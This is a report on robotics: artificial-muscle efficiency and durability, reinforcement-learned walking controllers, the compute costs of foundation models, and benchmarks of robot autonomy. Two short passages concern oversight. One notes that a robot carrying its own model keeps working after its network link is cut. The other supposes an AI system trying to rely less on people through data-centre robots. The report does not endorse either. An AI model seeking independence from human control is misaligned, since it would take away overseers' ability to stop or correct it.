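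An 80-fold saving at the actuators would also mean a smaller saving for the whole robot, because its computers and sensors use energy too. The illustrative robot in the previous section would run only 3.3 times as long if its actuators used no energy. The voltage converter would also need power. If it drew one watt while idle, it would use about 100 times the power the muscles needed to hold the leg up.

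Movement also wastes energy, because the muscles act as capacitors that must be charged and discharged on every cycle. As the leg sank back down, its muscles returned most of their electrical energy to the supply, which could not store it. Perfect recovery would have cut average power from 0.306 watts to 0.043, but suitable electronics did not exist. Energy recovery would matter most for running, where the muscles charge and discharge at every step. Buchner and colleagues list the lack of a running comparison between the two legs among the study's limitations.

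### Peak efficiency and whole-stroke efficiency

Pneumatic muscles provide a clearer measurement of efficiency during movement, which depends heavily on how far the muscle contracts. The flat fabric muscle that Feng, Feng and Li tested had a peak efficiency of 57% under compressed air, but over its full stroke it converted only 5.5% of the energy into work. Under vacuum, its peak efficiency was 22% and its full-stroke efficiency was 8.4%.

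The gap arises because the muscle pulls hardest at the start of its stroke. Its force falls as it shortens, reaching zero at full contraction, but the supply still has to provide air at full pressure. Near the end of the stroke, most of the energy in that air does no useful lifting. A designer could raise efficiency by stopping the muscle early, but would then need a longer muscle for the same movement.

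Peak efficiency rose to 64% when the team reused air by moving it from the muscle's outer skin into its inner pouches, instead of supplying the two separately. Efficiency also stayed above 29% for the first 70% of the stroke. Losses in the supply system may therefore be easier to fix than the muscle itself. The muscle was also limited to less than one full contraction per second, partly because its air supply was slow.

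Motors can also have low measured efficiency when researchers test them in real use rather than at their best speed. In the tests of the Unitree G1's arm, mechanical work made up only 10% of the predicted power. Comparing a motor's 90% peak with a muscle's 5.5% average would be misleading, and so would comparing the muscle's 57% peak with the G1's 10%. A fair test would give both actuators the same load, path and speed, and would count all energy losses between the battery and the joint.

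The same problem affects the figures for HARP, a pneumatic muscle that Eric Weissman, Jiefeng Sun and colleagues at Arizona State University published in March 2026. The university's *Giving robots more muscle can help them lose weight* (2026) describes it as a hollow, coiled tube that contracts when it inflates. An investor's blog post, *Two Papers, One Real Step Toward Artificial Muscle for Robots*, cites the team's paper in the journal PNAS for an efficiency of 29%, a power output of 1,930 watts per kilogram and a contraction of up to 75%. HARP is about five times as efficient as the fabric muscle if the 29% is an average over the full stroke, but about half as efficient if it is a peak. Either way, 29% is well below what a good motor achieves at its best speed.

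Power per kilogram is even less informative, because it usually leaves out the machine that supplies the air. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fabric Pneumatic Artificial Muscles Based on the Drawstring Principle*, built a muscle out of fabric, plastic film and coated steel wire. It weighs 13 grams and can lift 5.75 kilograms by about 15 centimetres, which is nearly as much work as the robot arm did in lifting the two-litre bottle. Its peak power is 4,980 watts per kilogram, or 66 watts in all. If it had to carry a one-kilogram compressor and battery, that would fall to about 65 watts per kilogram. (Figures for human muscle are flattering in the same way, since they leave out the heart and lungs.)

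### Lighter muscles, lower voltages and power on board

Since 2024, researchers have made progress on several of the leg's weaknesses, though mostly in separate devices. Joo and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the leg, made the muscles lighter. Liquid makes up nearly 90% of a typical electrohydraulic muscle's mass, so they replaced most of it with air. They kept a little liquid where the electrodes close, because the electric field is strongest there and would otherwise cause electrical breakdown in the air. This cut one test muscle's mass from 1.9 grams to 0.3 grams with almost the same stroke.

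A kilogram of the new muscle can do up to 33.5 joules of work in one contraction, compared with 7.4 for the muscles in the 2024 leg and about 40 for human muscle. Lifting the two-litre bottle takes about 10 joules, so in principle it needs 0.3 kilograms of the new muscle rather than 1.4 of the old. Using a special insulating gas instead of air raised the new muscle's output to 51.4 joules per kilogram, more than human muscle. However, the muscles work less well upside down, because gravity pulls the liquid away from where it is needed. The air-filled version did 23.3 joules per kilogram in that position. This is a drawback for robots, because their limbs change position constantly. The new muscles also still needed up to 8,000 volts.

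Tynan and colleagues describe an actuator from ETH Zurich that works at a lower voltage, 1,100 volts, because its insulating layers are only five micrometres thick and have an unusually high permittivity. It can pull with five newtons, about the weight of half a litre of water, while contracting by 2%. But thin layers are hard to make without flaws. Some of them broke down at just 500 volts, and although the liquid recovered, the solid layer was permanently damaged. The researchers considered 800 volts reliable. Power supplies for the usual higher voltages can be small. *Soft Biomimetic Underwater Vehicles*, a review of swimming robots, mentions a converter that turns 5 to 10 volts into 5,000.

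High voltage is not necessarily dangerous, because the currents are small, but Buchner and colleagues found that their leg, which had exposed electrodes, could exceed established safety limits during very dynamic movements such as jumping. A robot that worked near people would need insulation and a fast cut-off, which would add weight.

The MIT and Bari fibres are the clearest step towards electrical muscles that need no outside equipment. According to *Electrofluidic fiber muscles* (Afsar, 2026), they are two millimetres thick, respond in 0.3 seconds and produce 50 watts per kilogram. A bundle lifted four kilograms, 200 times its own weight, by three centimetres. Another set bent a robot arm by 40 degrees and was soft enough for a handshake. Lifting the bottle in one second takes about 10 watts, so the fibres needed would weigh around 200 grams. That weight is reasonable for an arm, but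 it doesn't show how much electricity the fibres would use. Herbert Shea, a soft-robotics researcher in Lausanne who was not involved, called the work "a major advancement" for this kind of fibre, particularly for portability and power.

Air-powered robots can also work without external hoses. Arizona State University reports that HARP needs much less pressure than earlier muscles of its kind, which allowed the team to build a four-legged robot that walks while carrying its own power supply. This shows that such muscles can work away from a laboratory bench, but not whether the robot uses less energy than one with motors or how long it can walk.

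Some devices that their makers call artificial muscles contain a motor. Northwestern University's *‘Bone-ified muscles’ could be robots’ next flex* (2025) says that most soft actuators need heavy equipment and lack durability and force. The university's solution, which *Architected Soft Actuators for Artificial Musculoskeletal Systems* describes in detail, is a soft printed structure that lengthens or shortens when a servo motor twists it. It runs on a battery and can push 17 times its own weight. This is a promising way to soften a motor's movement, but the motor still heats up if it has to resist a load.

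### Wear and paid work

Artificial muscles would have to last much longer than most do now. In the May 2026 demonstration, Figure AI's robots handled one package every 2.9 seconds. A muscle that contracted once per package would reach 5,000 cycles in four hours. After that many cycles, the fabric muscle had lost 10.9% of its contraction because inflation was gradually tearing the edges of its air channels. A muscle with a life of 100,000 cycles would last a little over three days of continuous sorting, and one with a life of a million cycles about a month.

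The electrohydraulic muscles that Joo and colleagues tested all survived 100,000 cycles, but their movement began to weaken after about 1,000. The team attributes this to electric charge that stays in the plastic film when the voltage always has the same direction. Versions with and without air weakened similarly. Charge also builds up when a muscle holds a steady load for a long time, and its force then drops. A robot that stood for hours might therefore have to recharge its muscles repeatedly, even though they save the most energy when holding a steady load. Reversing the voltage can reduce the build-up, but each reversal requires discharging and recharging the muscle.

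Heat-driven muscles may first be useful in machines that move slowly and rarely. Chaurasiya, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Design, modelling and experimental validation of single and multisloped bipenniform architecture-based shape*, developed one with the building-equipment company Johnson Controls to open and close the flaps in ventilation ducts. Its wires lie at an angle, like the fibres in some thigh muscles, and pull with 257 newtons. The team reports that it costs 32% less and uses 8% less energy than a commercial motor-driven actuator. The energy figure may be unreliable, because the paper gives the power for the same force as 73.5 watts in one place and 84 watts in another, a bigger difference than the reported saving.

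No company appears to have put a muscle-driven robot to paid work by December 2026. The closest thing is factory equipment. The German company Festo sells pneumatic muscles, and Liu and colleagues used their drawstring muscle in a prototype machine that punches holes in metal sheets. Such a machine stays in one place and can use the factory's compressed air, so it doesn't have to carry its own supply. But the prototype demonstrates only a single movement, and efficiency matters less in a stationary machine than in a robot that has to carry its own energy.

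Artificial muscles could still become important for reasons other than efficiency. Fabric, plastic film and fishing line are cheap, and muscles made from them need no magnets or precision gears, which could ease shortages of those parts. The most useful next experiment on energy use would be to build the robot that Buchner and colleagues propose, which has two or four electrohydraulic legs, balances without a boom, carries its own power supply and recovers energy from its muscles.

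## What do learned controllers add to the hardware?

Two robots with identical actuators can use very different amounts of energy, because the controller sets how hard each joint pushes and when. A learned controller can find a way to walk that uses less energy, and it can make actuators that are hard to control, such as artificial muscles, precise enough to use. These gains add no weight, and a manufacturer can copy a working controller to every robot of the same design for almost nothing. Small controllers need very little computing power, but large models need much more, which can cancel some of the energy saved.

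### Learning to walk in simulation

Most learned walking controllers come from reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. A neural network receives sensor readings and outputs a target angle for each joint. A program gives the resulting movement a score, called the reward, and the training software adjusts the network to make high-scoring movements more likely.

A real robot would wear out long before it had practised enough, so the training takes place in simulation. In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 8,192 simulated copies of BRUCE, a 70-centimetre, 4.8-kilogram humanoid. The copies earned points for following the commanded speed, staying upright and lifting their feet, and lost points for stamping, jerky movements and hitting their own limbs. A full training run amounts to about six months of walking, but the network usually settled on a gait after about four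 hours on one desktop computer.

Simulators are never quite accurate, so the team varied the simulated floor's friction, the robot's weight and the strength of the motors, delayed commands by up to 10 milliseconds, and shoved the robots at random. A network that works under all these variations is more likely to work on the real robot. The transfer still took some manual work. For example, noisy sensors made stiff ankles unstable on the real BRUCE, so the team made the ankles less stiff.

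### Why a strong energy penalty makes a robot walk badly

The simplest way to teach a robot to save energy is to deduct points for using it:

score = task reward − weight × energy used

The weight on the energy penalty is hard to choose. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per second for a proper walk that takes 4 watts, and 0.6 points for a poor shuffle that takes 1 watt. With a weight of 0.1 points per joule, walking scores 0.6 and shuffling 0.5, so the robot learns to walk. If the weight is doubled, the scores fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so it learns to shuffle. A stronger penalty can also discourage the bursts of power that a robot needs to lift its feet clear of the ground or recover from a stumble.

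In simulations by Huang and colleagues, low weights on the energy term barely reduced energy use, while high weights made the robot unstable and caused frequent falls. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, found that an extra penalty on mechanical work could make the robot move on one leg. In other runs, the robot walked but used more energy per metre than without the penalty. Adding a reward for keeping a reasonable pace prevented both outcomes.

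ECO replaces the penalty with a limit. For slow walking, BRUCE had a budget of 60 joules per 24 seconds, or 2.5 watts on average. The training software adjusts the weight, written λ, by itself:

score = task reward − λ × (energy used − energy limit)

λ starts at zero, rises while the robot exceeds its budget and falls when the robot is within it. The pressure to save energy therefore fades before it ruins the gait. Engineers still have to choose the limit, but it is in joules, which are easier to reason about than an abstract weight. The team tried budgets from 20 to 100 joules and found that 60 gave the best balance between energy use and stability.

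### How much energy did better walking save?

Huang and colleagues compared ECO with two other controllers on the physical BRUCE robot: a model-based controller, which planned each step from equations describing the robot's mechanics, and a standard learned controller with an ordinary energy penalty. With each controller, BRUCE walked at about 0.12 metres per second in ten runs of ten seconds.

With ECO, the robot's motors used 1.75 watts on average, compared with 3.91 with the standard learned controller and 9.12 with the model-based one. The paper's headline figures, 2.3 times less and about 6 times less, come from a graph of cumulative energy, while the averages give ratios of 2.2 and 5.2. The standard deviations were about half the averages, so the exact ratios are uncertain. The robot saved energy by keeping its knees straighter, stepping more lightly and bobbing less, none of which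 had been programmed. In simulation, it withstood pushes about as well as it did with the standard learned controller.

Choi and colleagues took their idea from passive walkers, legged machines that can walk down a gentle slope without a motor. Early in training, they tilted gravity forward by 5 degrees while keeping the simulated floor flat, so that the robot could learn a gait in which gravity helped move it forward. They then gradually removed the tilt and used normal gravity for roughly the last 44% of training. A robot trained with a permanent tilt used twice as much energy when it walked on level ground at two metres per second.

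In some runs, the team added a human-motion prior. They gave a second network 127 recordings of human walking, adapted to the robot's body, and rewarded the robot for movements the network could not distinguish from the recordings. The team then tested four controllers on a real Unitree G1, with and without each addition. The table gives the cost of transport for forward walking, counting only mechanical work at the joints. The values for BRUCE are calculated from its power, weight and speed.

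| Robot and controller | Speed | Mechanical cost of transport |
|---|---|---|
| BRUCE, model-based | 0.12 m/s | 1.56 |
| BRUCE, standard learned | 0.13 m/s | 0.66 |
| BRUCE, ECO | 0.12 m/s | 0.30 |
| G1, standard learned | 1.2 m/s commanded | 0.581 |
| G1, tilted-gravity training | 1.2 m/s commanded | 0.555 |
| G1, human-motion prior | 1.2 m/s commanded | 0.521 |
| G1, both | 1.2 m/s commanded | 0.436 |

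The tilted-gravity method reduced the cost of transport by 16.3%, from 0.521 to 0.436, when used with the human-motion prior. Without the prior, the reduction was 4.5%, which is within the variation between trials. The 16.3% figure is also tentative, because the team tested only one trained network per method and ran two to six walks for each method and direction. In simulation, with three networks per method, the average reduction for forward walking with the prior was about 10%. Backward walking on the real robot didn't improve.

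By the same measure, ECO saved 55% compared with the standard learned controller and 81% compared with the model-based one. Much of the difference between the studies probably comes from their baselines. BRUCE's model-based controller was very wasteful, whereas the G1 with a human-motion prior already walked fairly economically. The two methods together saved 25% compared with the G1's standard controller.

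Speed probably matters too. BRUCE moved about a tenth as fast as the G1 was commanded to move, so any energy it wasted on bobbing and stamping was spread over very little distance. ECO's advantage was also smaller in simulation than on the real robot. In simulation, it used 25 to 45% less power than the standard learned controller, depending on the speed and the simulator. A software update is therefore unlikely to halve the energy use of a full-size humanoid that already has a well-trained gait.

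Neither study counted the heat in the motors' coils, which can exceed the mechanical work. Straighter knees need less torque, so the heat probably fell too, though by an unknown amount. At 1.2 metres per second, the 16.3% reduction is about 33 watts. If we ignore motor heat and assume that the G1's other components draw the 135 watts that Deniz and colleagues measured at rest, the battery would last about 11% longer.

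### Can learning make artificial muscles precise?

Artificial muscles are harder to control than motors because no simple rule links the command to the result. A muscle's length depends on its load as well as the command. Many also show hysteresis, meaning their response depends on their recent history. For example, a pneumatic muscle at a given pressure can have one length while inflating and another while deflating. It may also keep stretching slowly under a constant load, and its behaviour drifts as it ages.

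Pneumatic muscles can only pull, so a joint needs at least two, and small errors in each muscle add up. *A 7-DOF PAM-Driven Anthropomorphic Arm with Load-Adaptive, History-Aware Neural Control* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an arm built with 22 of these muscles and seven degrees of freedom. Even muscles from the same batch responded differently to the same pressure.

PAMY2 is a robot arm with four joints, each driven by a pair of pneumatic muscles. The muscles sit at the base and pull on tendons, which add friction that changes with the arm's position. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks*, Schneider, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict the torque at each joint from the latest commands and positions, instead of writing equations for the muscles and tendons. They trained it on 2,500 random movements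 of two seconds each, or about 1.4 hours of data.

The arm had no torque sensors to check these predictions against, so the team fed the predicted torques into a simulated arm and adjusted the network until the simulated arm moved like the real one. This learned model was more accurate than a conventional physics model with 37 fitted parameters. The team then used it to train controllers entirely in simulation. On the real arm, the table-tennis controller returned 96 of 100 balls. When the team trained the muscle model to match calculated torques instead of positions, the controller trained with it returned only 75.

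The main drawback is that the model becomes outdated as PAMY2's tendons stretch and its parts wear, so it has to be retrained on new data. Much heavier loads or tasks with a lot of contact could also make the model inaccurate, which matters because useful work often involves picking things up and pressing against them.

To handle changing loads, Wang and colleagues trained networks on data from a muscle carrying 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 kilograms. Another network estimates the current load from the muscle's recent pressure and length. The controller can treat a muscle's ageing as a change in load. One muscle still followed its targets well after 12 months without recalibration, and the arm kept working after the team removed one of its shoulder muscles. But the hand was up to 35 millimetres off target, enough to miss the neck of a bottle, and the arm relied on external cameras to track its shape.

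Extra muscles can also help. In *Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a controller in simulation for a flexible arm with 12 electrically heated muscles. The real arm reached its targets with an average error below 5 millimetres, even with up to three muscles disabled. It was more accurate with 12 independently controlled muscle channels than with six or three.

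Better actuator models can help conventional machines too. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion for a Heavy Hydraulic Robot Using an Actuator Model* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents equations for hydraulic cylinders that a computer can solve in under a microsecond. This made the simulation fast enough to train a walking controller for a four-legged robot weighing over 300 kilograms.

Learned control has therefore weakened the case against artificial muscles, at least for pneumatic and heat-driven ones. Electrohydraulic muscles would pose a similar control problem, because their force also drifts. The experiments with PAMY2 and the 22-muscle arm tested accuracy, so they don't show whether learned control would also make such robots more energy-efficient than motor-driven ones.

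### The power and delay of large models

Controllers that only handle walking are small. Judging by its layer sizes, the network that Choi and colleagues used has a little under a million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It ran 50 times a second, which a modern phone could easily do. Robot foundation models, which interpret images and instructions and produce movements, often have several billion parameters.

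Part of the difficulty is moving the model's parameters from memory to the processor. A model with three billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up six gigabytes. If the robot's memory can deliver 200 gigabytes per second, reading the model once takes 30 milliseconds, and producing a movement can require several passes. In *Enabling the Robotic Revolution*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed recent models from Physical Intelligence and Nvidia and concluded that smooth, responsive humanoid dexterity requires substantially more computing throughput, memory bandwidth and power efficiency than current systems provide.

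*Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) reports delays of hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds for large models, whereas robot control loops often run more than 50 times a second. The review takes these figures from papers published in 2023 and 2025, so newer models may be faster. Delays of this length are far too long for keeping balance. If a toppling humanoid's centre of mass is 0.7 metres above the ground, its lean grows by about 8% in 20 milliseconds but more than sixfold in half a second.

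Engineers can avoid this problem by splitting the work. A large model chooses what to do, or plans a short sequence of movements, while a small, fast controller keeps the robot upright and follows the plan. Even BRUCE's controller has two levels. Its network sets target angles 100 times a second, and a simple feedback loop turns them into torques 1,000 times a second.

The large model still uses energy if it runs on board. If it added 100 watts to the 493 watts that the illustrative 35-kilogram robot draws, the run time would fall from 2.0 hours to 1.7. If better actuators also halved the energy used for movement, the robot would run for 2.4 hours with the model on board and 3.1 hours without it, so the model would cancel about two-thirds of the gain from the actuators. Nearly all of the extra 100 watts would become heat inside the robot, which might then need fans or a larger body. According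 to *Foundation Models in Robotics*, limits on memory, processing, energy and heat prevent robots from carrying the largest and best-performing models.

Running the large model in a data centre removes most of this burden and adds little delay if the connection is good. A network round trip of 50 milliseconds would make a half-second decision 10% slower. But connections fail, so the robot must be able to stop safely using only its onboard hardware. A server in the same building would shorten the delay and avoid relying on the internet, but this setup suits a factory better than a search through collapsed buildings.

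Where the model runs also affects how easily people can stop a robot. If the robot depends on a remote model, its operator can monitor its instructions and stop it from planning new tasks by cutting the connection. A robot that carries the whole model can keep working without a network until its battery runs out.

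## What physical work can robots do without human help today?

Robots can already pick goods from warehouse shelves, unload containers and repeat a single factory job for days with very little human help. They are much worse at work that varies, such as cooking a meal or assembling furniture, even when it takes no more strength or battery life. The broadest survey is *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, February 2026), a review from the research institute Epoch AI.

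A robot is autonomous if nobody steers it while it works, but it may still need people before and after. Stretch, a mobile arm from Boston Dynamics, unloads heavy boxes by itself once an employee has brought it to the right place. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks and stows goods, and calls a person when it can't handle an item. Videos can make robots look more autonomous than they are. When 1X showed its Neo humanoid watering plants, the robot did not appear to be autonomous.

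### From camera images to movement

The most common kind of robot foundation model is the vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", directly into movements. The software cuts each image into small patches and converts the patches and the words into lists of numbers. A large neural network, usually pretrained on pictures and text, combines these to work out which part of the scene matters. It then produces joint commands, often for about the next second. A robot with two seven-jointed arms and 50 commands per second for each joint needs 700 numbers for one second of movement. The robot carries out some or all of the commands, takes new pictures and repeats the process.

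A robot hand reaching for a cup behind a bottle can go around the left or the right side, but the average of the two paths would knock the bottle over. Flow matching is one way to avoid this averaging. It starts with random numbers and adjusts them in small steps until they form one sensible movement. π0, a three-billion-parameter model from the American company Physical Intelligence, uses flow matching, and AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, has published a guide to adapting the model.

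Some newer models also predict what the cameras will see next. AWS, which sells the computing power for such models, reports that this helps robots handle objects more steadily. But these models are large. Nvidia's DreamZero has 14 billion parameters, so reading it from the same memory takes nearly five times as long as reading π0.

Engineers usually adapt a model to a task by fine-tuning it on demonstrations. A person repeatedly steers the robot through the task by remote control while a computer records the images and joint commands. Training then adjusts the model until it produces similar commands in similar situations. After that, the robot can work without a remote operator. Google DeepMind trained a robot to lace a shoe, and it succeeded 70% of the time in an easy set-up with 2,000 demonstrations and 40% of the time in a messier one with 3,000.

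Pretraining seems to help. The Toyota Research Institute ran 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones to compare a fine-tuned foundation model with models trained from scratch on single tasks. The pretrained model did at least as well on nearly all tasks.

General-purpose AI models can also supervise a robot model, such as a vision-language-action model. In tests by Anthropic, language models handled objects far better through such a model than by controlling the arm directly. The combination did worse than the robot model alone, although the best supervisors closed most of the gap. The strongest language models did help on tasks that the robot model couldn't do by itself. Progress in general AI could therefore make robots more capable even without more robot data.

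### Epoch AI's five levels

Rivière and Denain judged each task by its reliability, its speed compared with a person, its cost and operating constraints, and its transfer to new objects and places. They considered whichever robot did the task best, whatever its shape, and placed the task at one of five levels:

- Early research stage: robots have done only fragments of the task.
- Significant limits in lab: robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
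- Validated in lab: most of the necessary skills work fairly reliably in controlled conditions.
- Pilot deployment: robots do the task in the real world, within a limited area or scope.
- Production deployment: robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value and adequate safety and quality.

| Task | Level in February 2026 | Success rate | Speed compared with a person | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
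| Warehouse picking | Production deployment | over 99%, possibly 99.9% | close to human | many kinds of item, but a stable workplace |
| Parcel sorting | Validated in lab | about 95% | four times slower | not shown |
| Folding laundry | Validated in lab | 95% for T-shirts and shorts, 75% for harder items such as jeans | about five times slower for simple items | new items in a new home |
| Using a key and similar tasks | Significant limits in lab | about 52% on average | about five times slower with a key | not shown |
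| Furniture assembly | Early research stage | no complete attempt | — | not shown |

The picking figure comes from interviews with roboticists, not a published test. The 52% is Physical Intelligence's average success rate across its "Robot Olympics", a set of household challenges based on a proposal by Benjie Holson, according to eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test*. That average includes tasks other than using a key, so the success rate for precise insertion alone could be higher or lower.

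Robots can pick items in warehouses because the shelves, lighting and task stay the same and only the items change. Most demonstrations outside warehouses also keep the objects the same. Physical Intelligence's robot oriented its key correctly without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those locks. Such a robot may open familiar locks reliably but fail on new ones.

The same skill can therefore be ready for work in one place and far from ready in another. The Chinese battery maker CATL claims that humanoid robots plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. But no robot had attempted to connect all the cables inside a PC case, where space is tight and the arm can block the camera's view. In the closest attempt at furniture assembly, a robot at Berkeley positioned shelf planks while a person drove all the screws.

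Laundry is the best evidence that robots can apply their skills in new settings. Physical Intelligence's π0.6 model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home that was new to it. DYNA Robotics' robots have been used more commercially. They folded over 200,000 towels for ten clients in three months, and about 2,000 (1%) were rejected. However, towels vary much less than a family's laundry.

Robots typically took three to ten times as long as people, but Rivière and Denain don't consider speed the main obstacle. A robot that works 20 hours a day at a third of human speed does as much as a person does in nearly seven hours. At a tenth of human speed, it does two hours' worth, which may be fine in an empty house but not on a production line.

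Robots navigate far better than they handle most objects. Thousands of autonomous trucks haul material in mines, underwater vehicles inspect pipes and cables commercially, and delivery robots serve small zones in several cities. Navigation tolerates larger position errors, since a robot can cross a room ten centimetres off course but can't grasp a glass with the same error.

Better actuators would fix few of robots' failures at handling objects, because tasks like turning a key or lacing a shoe take very little force or energy. Better hands and touch sensors might help more.

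### What does a 99% success rate mean over a shift?

Suppose a robot performs 1,000 actions in an eight-hour shift and needs a person's help whenever one fails. Then:

expected interventions = number of actions × (1 − success rate)

At 99%, the robot needs 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 interventions per shift, or one every 48 minutes. If each takes two minutes, the robot uses 20 minutes of an attendant's time per shift, so one attendant could look after at most 24 such robots.

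| Success rate per action | Interventions per shift | Chance of a shift with none | Robots per attendant, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | practically zero | 4 |
| 99% | 10 | 0.004% | 24 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 37% | 240 |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% | 2,400 |

Raising a robot's success rate from 99% to 99.9% removes nine-tenths of the human work of handling failures. This calculation assumes that failures are independent, but in practice they tend to cluster, because a new type of packaging can cause every robot in a building to fail at the same time.

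The number of errors a robot makes depends on how many actions it takes as well as its success rate. A robot that sorts a package every 2.9 seconds handles about 9,900 in eight hours. At a 95% success rate, it would get nearly 500 of them wrong, and at 99.9%, about ten.

Long tasks are even harder because every step has to succeed. If a chore has 20 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the whole chore succeeds 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). At 95% per step, that falls to 36%. This may be one reason robots can wipe a counter and load a dishwasher but have not cleaned a whole kitchen.

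A robot that notices its failures can do much better because it can try again. If it succeeds on 90% of attempts and always gets a second try, it succeeds 99% of the time. This only works when the failure can be undone, as with a dropped parcel but not a dropped wine glass or an overcooked steak. When the robot can't recover, it should at least stop and call someone. *Data centers to factory floors* (Stevens, 2026) describes factory robots from Walden Robotics that keep learning on the job and ask for help when they need it.

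### Progress since February

Robots have improved fastest at parcel sorting. In a one-hour video, the robot that Rivière and Denain assessed was about four times slower than a human worker. By May, when Figure AI streamed its 200-hour run, the speed gap had almost disappeared. But all the packages passed through one kind of workstation, so the run didn't test whether the robots could sort parcels in other setups. Outsiders also can't rule out that people helped the robots remotely.

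In June, AgiBot streamed several of its G2 robots doing quality inspection on a consumer-electronics line. They handled 17,625 units in just over 64 hours across six days, with a success rate of 99.99%, according to *机器人连续6天工厂作业直播，作业成功率达99.99%！* (何, 2026), a report for China's *Science and Technology Daily*. That rate implies about two failures. IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* gives 99.9% for a G2 that worked 140 hours without a break on a line at the electronics company Longcheer. These results show impressive endurance, but they aren't evidence that the robots could handle other objects or settings, because a production line presents the same few objects in the same positions all day. A success rate alone also doesn't measure how often people stepped in.

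The American start-up Generalist aims for broader skills. Its GEN-1 model, which Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) covered in April, can improvise new movements when something disrupts its work. PR Newswire's *Elite Robots Collaborates with Generalist AI on Next-Gen Embodied AI* (2026), a press release from the maker of the robot arms, reports more than 1,800 block stackings and 200 box foldings without human intervention. A robot that failed at box folding 1.5% of the time would still complete a perfect run of 200 about once in 20 attempts. The 1,800 stackings are stronger evidence and suggest a failure rate below about 0.2% for stacking. Transfer requires working with unfamiliar objects in an unfamiliar building, which is harder than recovering from a nudge.

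The largest numbers come from robots with narrower jobs. Stretch robots have unloaded 50 million boxes and now handle about 800,000 a week, according to company figures in Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). Even at 99.9% reliability, people would have to deal with about 800 of those boxes every week. The totals cover many customers' sites, so Stretch has shown some ability to work in different warehouses, though only at one task. Digit, a humanoid from Agility Robotics, has worked for over 65,000 hours across customers' facilities, including a factory where it handles bearing components.

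Amazon had deployed a million robots by July 2025, but Rivière and Denain note that most of them have limited autonomy. In October 2025 the company presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms. Amazon had stopped using it in its operations by late February but kept the underlying technology, according to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025). In June 2026, Amazon unveiled a mobile robot that responds to conversational instructions (Reuters, *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push*, 2026).

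Amazon's latest robotics model, FAR-1, beats GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on some visual tasks in the company's own evaluations (Le Monde Informatique, *Amazon dévoile FAR-1, un modèle multimodal dédié à la robotique*, 2026). Recognising objects in a picture helps a robot, but these results don't measure how often it can pick them up.

Other companies are still moving from trials to regular work. RoboForce, which builds robots for heavy industrial labour, was running its first pilots in the energy sector by November 2025, according to RoboticsTomorrow (2025). It raised another $52 million in March 2026, partly to prepare for commercial manufacturing (SiliconANGLE, *RoboForce raises $52M to develop physical AI robots for industrial labor*, 2026).

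Some robots are also starting to help build and maintain the infrastructure that AI runs on. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* reports trials in which robots restart equipment and handle network connections. One worker feared that robots could take over 80% of the work, but that figure isn't a measurement. *Meta’s Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots* (Ticong, 2026) reports that 72-ton machines from Built Robotics are helping with construction at a solar site for Meta's Hyperion data centre. These jobs would matter to an AI system trying to rely less on people, but each covers only a small part of keeping a data centre running.

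Stanford's AI Index found that robots still fail at about 88% of household tasks, as reported in April in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026). This is consistent with a 95% success rate on T-shirts, because the average depends heavily on which chores are included, and companies choose which ones they demonstrate.

Independent tests could settle such questions, but few exist. The blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* explains that a tester needs either a large simulation or real robots, with someone to put the objects back after every attempt. RoboArena makes testing easier by having volunteers compare two robot models at a time. Each model then gets a rating like a chess player's, a method that *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* recommends because it needs fewer trials. The ratings show which model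 is better, but not whether either is good enough to work unsupervised. Some teams already show signs of gaming the system, having volunteered as assessors and then left many of their evaluations unfinished.

### The shortage of training data

Companies can't download the experience a robot needs. Web pages contain trillions of words, but hardly any record the joint commands for folding a shirt. A large language model may train on ten trillion words, which would take one person about 76,000 years to read without a break. Ambi Robotics trained its warehouse model on 20 million images from over 150,000 hours of robot work, or about 17 years of non-stop operation (RoboticsTomorrow's *Ambi Robotics Deploys PRIME-1* (2025)). Words and robot images aren't equivalent, but the difference in scale is very large, and Ambi's data came only from warehouses.

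The shortage is visible in how much computation companies use to train robot models. Epoch AI estimated the training computation of 26 models that researchers had tested on real objects, and fitted a trend to the 14 largest for their time. In August 2025, the trend for manipulation models stood at about 2 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, roughly 1% (plausibly from about 0.3% to 5%) of the trend for the largest AI models in any field. Some well-known robot models were far below the trend. Training Physical Intelligence's π0.5 took about 6 × 10²² operations, around 8,000 times fewer than xAI's language model Grok 4.

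Several companies that build robot models, such as Google DeepMind, also train much larger models for other purposes. They could use more computation for robot models, so Epoch AI concludes that they probably lack enough data to make it worthwhile. Hardware constraints may also contribute. The 1% is probably an overestimate of the effort that goes into robot data itself, because it includes training any language or image model that helps control the robot.

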